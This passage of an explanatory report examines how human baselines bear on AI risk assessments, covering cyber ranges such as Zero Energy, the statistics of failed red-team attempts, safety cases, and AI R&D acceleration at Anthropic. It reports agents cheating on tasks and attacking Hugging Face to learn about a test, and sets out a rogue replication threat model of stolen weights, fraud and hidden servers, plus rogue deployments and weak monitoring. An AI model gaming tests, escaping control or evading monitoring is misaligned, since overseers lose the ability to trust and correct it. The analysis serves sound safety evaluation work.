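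Poor human timings can make an AI look weaker than it is, which for a safety team is a worse error than making it look stronger. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied heavily on "first blood" times from contests, meaning the fastest competitor's time. If the fastest team takes ten minutes on a challenge that would take a typical expert an hour, the study counts it as a ten-minute task, and an AI that solves it gets credit for only ten minutes. Competitors also often work in teams, so their combined working time may be much longer than the recorded time. Peters found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of the time, and acknowledged that the contest times could be a significant reason why it was so much lower than METR's figures for software. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters added that the other human times had relied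 on AI help instead of timed professionals.

### The Last Ones

A real attacker has to link many steps, which short tasks do not test. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In one, The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

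In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

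By the summer, four publicly released models with private weights had finished The Last Ones, one of them in six out of ten attempts and another in seven. UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3 could also finish it, though only once in ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and its developer planned to let anyone download the weights. About four months earlier, only one model had ever completed the task.

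The 20 hours are an estimate for the whole attack, and AISI gives no human success rate to compare with the models' scores. Some experts might finish in 12 hours, and others might miss a step and never finish. So the results show that a model can complete an attack of roughly that size, but not that it is more reliable than a person.

The range is also easier than most real networks. Nobody defends it, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker, and its designers made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI reasonably concluded from the first result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. David Slater, who co-founded a company that uses AI for red-teaming, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that testers were still "very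 far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

Some newer tests use real products but don't compare AI with people. The security lab Irregular sorts its 226 challenges by predicted difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Below the Elite level, the predictions seem to be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for AI. AISI makes a similar point about the hours a task takes people, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

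### How good are the human baselines?

These comparisons depend on the people as much as on the AI, but researchers often say little about the people. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests of how well AI understands images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had. Hacking studies may be better or worse, but leaving out such details is common in AI testing.

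*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets a higher standard. Developers should describe the participants and also report how the test conditions differed between the people and the AI. If a test has no human comparison, they should explain why and justify whatever they use instead. These rules would work just as well for hacking.

Lin and colleagues recruited well for the university study, finding testers through referrals and professional groups and collecting details of their qualifications and the flaws they had previously published. But ten volunteers are a small sample, and their scores ranged from 25 to 111, so "better than nine out of ten professionals" could easily have been six or seven out of ten with different volunteers. The Hack The Box contest had hundreds of teams, but anyone could enter, and the report gives their contest rank instead of their experience. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier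 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI labels its short tasks by the experience they typically require, with ten years or more for the expert level. The labels don't show how many people with that experience would succeed.

Motivation is harder to judge. Lin and colleagues paid each tester a flat $2,000, whereas a criminal's income depends on breaking in. The instructions asked testers to work as they would for a client and to put serious flaws first, but the scoring gave extra credit for technical difficulty. One tester had the highest seriousness score of all but came third among the humans, behind two who exploited harder flaws. A contest motivates the teams near the top, but the many teams that solved nothing may have lost interest after an hour.

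In the university study, the testers and the agents used the same kind of machine with standard hacking software, but they did not have equal access to the target, as with the browser page and the old server. An agent that could use a browser well would have removed one of the testers' main advantages.

The biggest difference between these studies and the reference adversary is teamwork. RAND's OC3 attacker is ten experienced professionals who work together for months, but the university's ten testers worked separately for about ten hours each. Between them, the testers found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed. The best version of ARTEMIS found nine. The testers had ten times as many working hours in total, and ten runs of ARTEMIS would probably have found more than one run did. But an agent that outscores nine of the ten testers individually can still find far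 fewer flaws than all ten would find as a team.

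## What does it prove when expert testers find no way in?

All ten professionals who attacked the university network found flaws. The result is harder to interpret when capable people search a system and find no way in. The system may be secure, or they may have missed something that a different attacker would notice. In December 2026, AISI reported that two AI models had broken into a simulated network in every run that finished, even though security experts had reviewed the network.

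### A network with no planted way in

The network is a cyber range called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, such as The Last Ones, it has no weak route that the designers left for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest range so far. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether a model by itself can find and use a way through a well-designed company network.

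AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, helped review its design. The reviewers presumably knew of no complete route through the network, since AISI would have had good reason to close one.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives details from the technical report. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart. It has many of the defences a careful company would use, including a separate workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of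 the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months people had needed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a poor comparison because the people were building the network and the model was attacking it.

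EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, as the control model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range was not easy for every advanced model, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different instructions.

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical for hacking, because the models had devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

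### How much like a real attack was it?

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test measured what the models could do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Security software ran automatically on the network, but no team was watching for intruders or responding to them. Staff at a real company would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack and nearly two days to notice one by GPT-6 Astra, but the test cannot show whether they would have done so.

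Some of the network's technical defences were also weaker than they could have been. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. It is hard to say whether that made the attack easier, because a larger network offers more ways in but takes longer to search.

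The most serious problem was an error in the network's configuration that let the models reach internal systems from the start, as if an earlier intruder had already gained a foothold. They still had no login details. The results are therefore good evidence that the models could get from a foothold to full control of the research systems, but weak evidence that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

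The configuration error does not explain the whole result. It was part of the network, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Real networks have configuration errors too, and this one remained after five months of work by people trying to make the network secure.

AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have performed better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or a human giving directions. Help Net Security adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

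Zero Energy is only a partial counterexample to the bounding argument, which starts from a capable team that tried to cause the harm and failed. The experts here reviewed a design rather than attacking a finished network for months, and a reviewer can approve a sound plan that somebody then builds incorrectly. The result does count against the common assumption that a network has no way in because the qualified people who examined it know of none. It also surprised the people who built the test. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

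### What zero successes can show

Suppose human experts had attacked a network like this one 30 times and failed every time. Those failures would be evidence that the network was hard to break into, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence would be.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Assume that *p* is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another once you know *p*. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If *p* were large, a long series of failures would be very unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the series would happen only 5% of the time:

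(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 failures, the limit is about 9.5%. For *n* failures, it can be approximated as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper limit on the chance of success | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
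| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

One failed attempt rules out almost nothing. A company would need about 300 failed attempts to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a similar attempt has at most a 1% chance of succeeding. That is far more than most companies could afford if each attempt took a skilled person several weeks.

After 30 failures, the true chance is probably well below the upper limit of 9.5%, and it could be zero. An analyst who began by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now estimate the chance at about 3% and be 95% sure that it was below 9.2%. An analyst who started with good reasons to think the network weak would give higher figures. A safety team should still care about the upper limit, because it is the highest chance that the tests leave plausible.

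The same reasoning works in reverse for an attacker that always succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower limit of about 78% on its chance of success, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 give about 76%. A dozen runs were therefore enough to show that both models could break into this network reliably, though it would take far more than a dozen failures to show that a network was safe.

### Why the limit covers only attackers like those tested

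The calculation treats the attempts as a sample, so 30 failures by one kind of attacker are weak evidence about another kind, just as a survey of students is weak evidence about pensioners. For example, if AISI had run GPT-5.6 Sol on the Zero Energy range 300 times and it had failed every time, the formula would have put that model's chance of success at 1% or less. That figure might have been correct, but it would not have applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later and which succeeded in every completed run. In tests on real products, Irregular likewise found that GPT-6 Astra discovered and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

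An attempt also has to last as long as a real attacker's would. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took more than five hours. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures and no successes, and the formula would have given an upper limit of 22%. That limit would have been fair for five-hour attacks, but the model succeeded every time when it could keep going.

Attempts by similar people may not be independent. Suppose all 30 testers took the same training course, which left out the one idea needed to get in. They would all fail for the same reason, and their 30 failures would provide little more evidence than one. If ten testers came from each of three such courses, the exercise would be closer to three attempts than to 30, and the limit would be 63% instead of 9.5%. A sponsor who wants a stronger result should therefore look for testers with different backgrounds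 before paying for more of the same kind.

When expert testers find no way in, their result applies only to the system they tested, and a company's network changes whenever someone adds a machine or installs an update. Attackers change too. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published after AISI released its results, says in its summary that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If a company passed an expert security test a year ago, the attackers may have changed more since then than its network has.

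### Expert hours as evidence for safeguards

AI developers face the same problem when they test the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing a model. They ask skilled testers to try to get forbidden help from the model. The testers' failure supports the claim that a criminal would fail too, provided the testers were at least as capable as the criminal and tried at least as hard.

Testing effort is easier to measure in hours than in attempts. A tester might send a model a hundred slightly different messages in an afternoon, and it is unclear whether that counts as a hundred attempts or one. If the chance of success is the same in every hour of work, then after *H* hours with no success, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/*H* per hour.

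If a developer reports that experts spent 1,000 hours on a model's safeguards and never got past them, that result shows only that success takes at least about 330 hours on average, not that it takes more than 1,000. RAND's OC3 attacker, a team of ten experienced professionals, could put in 330 hours in less than a week.

You can also treat the whole exercise as one failed attempt. The upper limit is then 95%, so the result does not rule out a 95% chance that a second exercise of the same size would succeed. The 1,000 hours are therefore good evidence only about attackers who will work for much less time than that.

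The assumption that every hour is equally useful is often wrong. Attackers may use up their best ideas early, so that later hours add less, or they may build on what they have learned, so that long attempts are worth more than short ones. Long attempts seem to have worked better on Zero Energy. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded within 15.4 hours, but twelve runs of five hours each would have given 60 hours without a success, and the formula would then have put the average time to success at 20 hours or more. A developer should therefore report how the hours were divided as well as the total, because a thousand people spending an hour each on a model is a very different test from five people spending 200 hours each.

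Repairs make total testing hours harder to interpret. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI bases its confidence in the model's safeguards partly on internal and external testing, and it fixes the weaknesses that testers find. It also repeated old jailbreaks to check that they no longer worked, and ran new rounds of automated attacks. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but each repair changes the system under test. If testers worked for 1,000 hours and last succeeded in hour 900, only the final 100 hours tested the safeguards in their final form. Those 100 hours support an upper limit of one success per 33 hours. The earlier work still provides some evidence about the parts that did not change, but a developer that counts all 1,000 hours equally overstates the evidence for the repaired safeguards.

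A refusal rate measures how well a model handles a wide range of known attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But the rate doesn't measure how much work an attacker would need to find a request that succeeds, and an attacker who finds a reliable one can reuse it. The hours experts spend looking for one give some idea of that work, so a developer needs both measures.

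Human testers sometimes act as a misaligned model to see whether a developer's controls would stop it. The same limits apply when those testers fail to get past the controls.

### How a safety case uses the figures

Hours of testing mean little until someone explains what they are evidence for. A safety case explains this with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Companies in nuclear energy, aviation and railways have used safety cases for years. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to the risk of cyberattacks from AI. The template starts with a broad claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack, and divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. It also records "defeaters", reasons the evidence might fail to support a claim.

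The template uses an inability argument, which has to hold even without safeguards. One of its examples is a person with no technical expertise who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest ways to cause harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

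A developer can no longer make that argument about hacking for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. It has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold, and this is where expert hours come in. A simple version of the argument might have four parts:

1. The risk of misuse is acceptable as long as the safeguards hold against the attackers in the threat model.
2. Those attackers would spend no more than 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards.
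3. Expert testers spent 1,000 hours trying and did not succeed.
4. The testers were at least as skilled as the attackers and had at least as much access to the model.

The testers' record can establish only the third part, which gives less protection than it appears to. At the upper limit of three successes per 1,000 hours, an attacker who spent 100 hours would have a 26% chance of success. The developer would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a success to bring that chance below 1%. Many attackers, or many copies of one attacker, would raise the overall risk.

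A developer could reasonably reply that its experts are much better than the attackers it worries about, so the real risk is far lower. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from the fourth part of the argument, where the developer compares the testers with the people they stood in for. For example, it could give experts and novices the same safeguards to attack and measure how much sooner the experts succeed. If nobody in either group succeeds, the developer has to make the comparison with weaker safeguards.

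Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits on overall risk because, they argue, current tests cannot support such limits and the numbers would make the assessment look more rigorous than it is. This is a good reason not to present the 26% as a forecast. The calculation is still a useful check on the developer's wording, because it shows when a claim about safeguards is more confident than the hours of testing justify.

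How the template handles new kinds of attack has become more important since 2024. Goemans and colleagues thought it might be impossible to test for unforeseen attacks, and considered it speculative that future models would produce any. AISI has now observed two models doing original security research in a simulated network. For such attacks, the template relies on the developer to monitor how people use the model after release, revise the safety case when something new appears, and respond effectively.

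Monitoring also reduces what a developer needs to show through expert testing. If the developer can detect an attacker after 20 hours and close the account, the safeguards have to hold for about 20 hours per account, plus whatever the attacker can gain by opening new ones. A thousand hours of testing without a successful attack is much better evidence that the safeguards can do this than that nobody will ever get through. This argument no longer applies once the developer publishes the model's weights, because it can't cut off access and the safeguards would have to hold for as long as attackers kept trying.

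## Can human workers measure the risk of AI acting on its own?

Developers can stop a person who misuses a model by closing their account, but that doesn't help if the model itself, working inside the company that built it, pursues a goal nobody gave it. Developers assess this autonomy risk largely by asking how much of a skilled employee's work the model can do.

There are two reasons to compare the AI with employees instead of attackers. An AI that could do a research team's work might improve its own successors faster than anyone could test or secure them, and an AI that could work for weeks without help could spend those weeks on a harmful project. There is no long record of AI systems doing either, but a company knows what its junior researchers can do because it hires them, gives them work and checks the results.

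### From one job to the pace of progress

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used job titles as thresholds, and both have also used the speed of research.

| Policy | Human comparison | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | An entry-level researcher who works remotely | It can do the whole job |
| OpenAI, 2025 (High) | A strong mid-career research engineer | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher such an assistant in 2024 |
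| OpenAI, 2025 (Critical) | A research scientist, or the pace of progress in 2024 | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth for several months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had a category called "model autonomy". Its highest level included a model that could earn enough money to keep itself running and copy itself outside the company. The 2025 version replaced that category with a narrower one for AI self-improvement, and moved replication to a list of risks that needed more research.

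Alongside the entry-level researcher test, Anthropic's 2024 policy included a test of whether one year would bring as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. The company has since dropped the researcher test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July 2026 policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the earlier pace, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

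A threshold defined by a job title is easy to picture but gives poor warning. A model might do nine tenths of a junior researcher's work, fail at the rest, and still speed up the whole company. METR (2026) raised this objection in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, arguing that the company had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before full automation. A test that measures the pace of research would catch this case, but only after the acceleration has begun, unless the company is willing to act on a forecast. It also requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

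The two companies' tests of pace also differ widely. If a new generation of models used to take 20 weeks, Anthropic's threshold would be met when it took about ten weeks, and OpenAI's Critical threshold when it took four.

### What the timed workers knew

Software time horizons measure AI capability more finely than job titles do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of the best model in early 2025 at about 50 minutes. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP asked METR's David Rein to explain that figure in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

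The estimates then became much less certain. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, its estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. According to METR (2026), most of the tasks in its original set took human contractors eight hours or less. The set was therefore running out of hard tasks, as AISI's hacking tests later did. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

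Forecasters nonetheless rely heavily on these figures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, called METR's set of tasks the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Many people who share the graph think it means models may soon replace a large share of office workers. It helps to know who the human workers were before drawing that conclusion.

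METR timed people who had relevant expertise but were new to the code. They did not know why the software worked as it did, which parts were fragile, or what its owners had already tried. In a small comparison on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. If that ratio held in general, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would equal roughly 16 minutes to an hour of a maintainer's time.

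The right worker to compare an AI with depends on the risk. The maintainer's time is the better measure of whether a model can replace employees, because employees know their own code. The contractor's time is a fair comparison for an AI that has got into an unfamiliar system, because the AI wouldn't know the code either. METR's time horizons therefore suit the second case better, although people mostly cite them for the first.

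Human times also assume that the worker does the task honestly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Interviewer Robert Wiblin's account of the study quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often "in flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider". Wiblin thinks developers cause this by rewarding models for appearing to have solved a problem. If a model gets its score by cheating, the hours a person needs for an honest solution are a poor measure of what the model can do. Willingness to cheat is also relevant to autonomy risk, but a time horizon does not measure it.

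### Twice the pace at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

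The public part of the evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

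METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This attribution matters more than the speed, because progress can accelerate for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and traced it mainly to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders cannot check why METR thinks the present case is different, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to withhold most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

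In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that outsiders would have trouble seeing the acceleration towards potential recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better AI. The released models alone show one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The steady acceleration appears when the models that Anthropic used internally are added. An assessor who tests only public models may therefore learn that the pace has passed a threshold some months after the company could have known.

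Anthropic's own account changed during the same months. In its public August risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

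A factor of 1.97 is no safer than a factor of 2. The difference mattered only because the policy attached a consequence to the round number 2. The uncertainty in the measurement was many times larger than that difference.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If a company's progress has doubled, its researchers must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimated the size of their speedup in three steps.

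1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. Where methods used to provide half of the progress, they must now arrive three times as fast. Where they provided two thirds, the figure is 2.5.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each. With no extra computing power, a threefold gain in methods needs a ninefold gain in work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three for methods, which gives four to nine for work.
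3. Good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so keeping up the new pace takes more work each month. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a factor of ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12, which fits the estimate. But the estimate depends on the square in the second step, and it would change a lot under a different assumption about how much experiments matter. People are also poor judges of their own speed. METR criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February report for its small sample, the wording of its questions, and counting one missing answer as a "no".

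Another estimate is based on how much code researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, pointed out that this does not amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagreed.

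Cotra's factor of ten also shows the limits of describing AI as extra staff. Cotra's comparison is a researcher who lives through ten days for every calendar day. Ten researchers get less than ten times as much done as one, because they have to share ideas, wait for each other and agree on a plan. No company could match this speedup by hiring, so a threshold stated as a number of additional employees would understate it.

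### Faster work that still falls short of an employee

Epoch AI tested whether six recent models could do its staff's jobs, using tasks from their regular work such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague, and no model met that standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index would not have predicted this gap.

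These percentages measure the share of the grading criteria that a model's work satisfied, so a score of 65% does not mean that the model can do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in October, that shows the kind of error the unmet criteria can reflect. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budgets so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent employee might also set the budgets too low, but would be expected to notice the mistake before writing up the result.

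In the November round, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and fail to recognise which findings were important. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and staff had begun handing that work over.

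This result is compatible with METR's. Benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks, where someone has already decided what to do and how to tell whether it worked. An employee also has to make those decisions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found a similar pattern with Claude Fable 5.2. He judged it "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

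An AI model can make a worker several times as fast without being able to do the whole job. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week on well-specified work and one day deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the well-specified work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.4 days and the whole week's work takes 1.4 days. The researcher is now about 3.6 times as fast, but the AI would fail any test of whether it could replace the researcher, because it cannot do the fifth day's work.

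By the same arithmetic, the researcher can work at most five times as fast if the fifth day's work still takes a day, however quickly the AI does the first four days' work. A tenfold speedup is possible only if at most a tenth of the original work still takes people as long as before. So if Cotra's estimate is right, AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers with much of their judgement as well as their coding, or the researchers must have changed what they spend their time on.

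The second possibility is quite likely part of the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive display of their data may save many hours of manual work, but they would never have built the display without AI. AI has made them vastly faster at that task while adding only a little to the value of their work.

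For a safety threshold, Epoch's test is useful evidence against AI fully replacing researchers but weak evidence against AI accelerating their work. Epoch's staff study AI but don't train frontier models, so their work is only loosely related to Anthropic's. METR, which looked at model training, found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of it without people, though researchers described "signs of life". In November 2026, Anthropic could still have argued about whether its models met the old threshold of an entry-level researcher, but it had already conceded that they met the new one.

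### Could an AI pay its own way?

An AI that acted on its own outside a company would need money and computers. In 2024 METR worked through how it might get them, in what it called the rogue replication threat model. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's weights leave the developer's control, because someone steals or publishes them or because the model copies itself.
2. Agents running on those weights earn money, for instance through fraud.
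3. They spend the money on computing power and run more copies.
4. They hide their computers well enough that the authorities cannot shut them all down.

METR found no decisive barrier at any step. According to the summary *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that such agents could earn a good deal from existing scam markets and get chips through illegitimate channels, and that shutting them down would probably be impractical once they were well hidden.

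The second step depends most on human criminals. METR used business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to trick a company into sending money. It estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FBI counted about $2.9 billion in reported losses from this fraud in 2023, 5% of which is about $145 million, so METR's figure must include losses the FBI didn't count.

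The size of the market is well documented, but the 5% is an assumption. Human earnings show that people can steal this money, but not what share a newcomer could take from established gangs, or how much it could keep after moving the money through accounts that banks watch. If agents sent far more fraudulent emails than people do, companies might also start checking payments more carefully, which would shrink the market for everyone. The 5% could also be too low, because agents that write well in every language could reach victims whom today's criminals ignore.

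The fourth step uses human criminals differently. People have hidden servers from the police for years, and METR reasoned that agents could do so too if they applied the same methods competently. Because this argument relies on criminals who succeeded, it requires agents at least as careful as those who were never caught. The third step depends much less on human ability and mainly on the price of chips and how strictly sellers check their customers.

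In 2024, METR decided not to prioritize a separate threshold for rogue replication and to concentrate on more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations. Since then, some of the steps to rogue replication have become easier. The first is easier to satisfy without any escape, since the developer of Kimi K3, a model that completed a simulated takeover of a company network, planned to publish its weights. Agents are also far better than the models of 2024 at the hacking they would need for theft. However, none of the hacking tests required a model to earn money and keep itself running. OpenAI's agents were not attempting this either when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to learn about a test.

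Attention has meanwhile moved to agents that stay inside AI companies. METR's pilot study in early 2026 examined "rogue deployments", in which agents would run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. Such agents would already have the weights and could use the company's own computers, so they would not need to commit fraud or buy chips. The earnings of human criminals are therefore irrelevant to this version of the threat. The main question is whether the company would notice, and a better human comparison is an employee who misuses its systems.

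### When weakness is the main safeguard

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims that differ from what people intended. A year earlier, it had called the risk of sabotage by its models very low but not negligible, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records. METR examined the newer claim in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training.

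METR had reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4.6 that May, when it reviewed the danger of a model automating research. It would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not do the work.

The argument that a model is unable to carry out a long covert project is attractive because it holds whatever the model's aims are. Once the model is able to, the case for its safety has to rest on what it will choose to do and on whether anyone would catch it. METR found both parts of that case weak. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public, it also thought the monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

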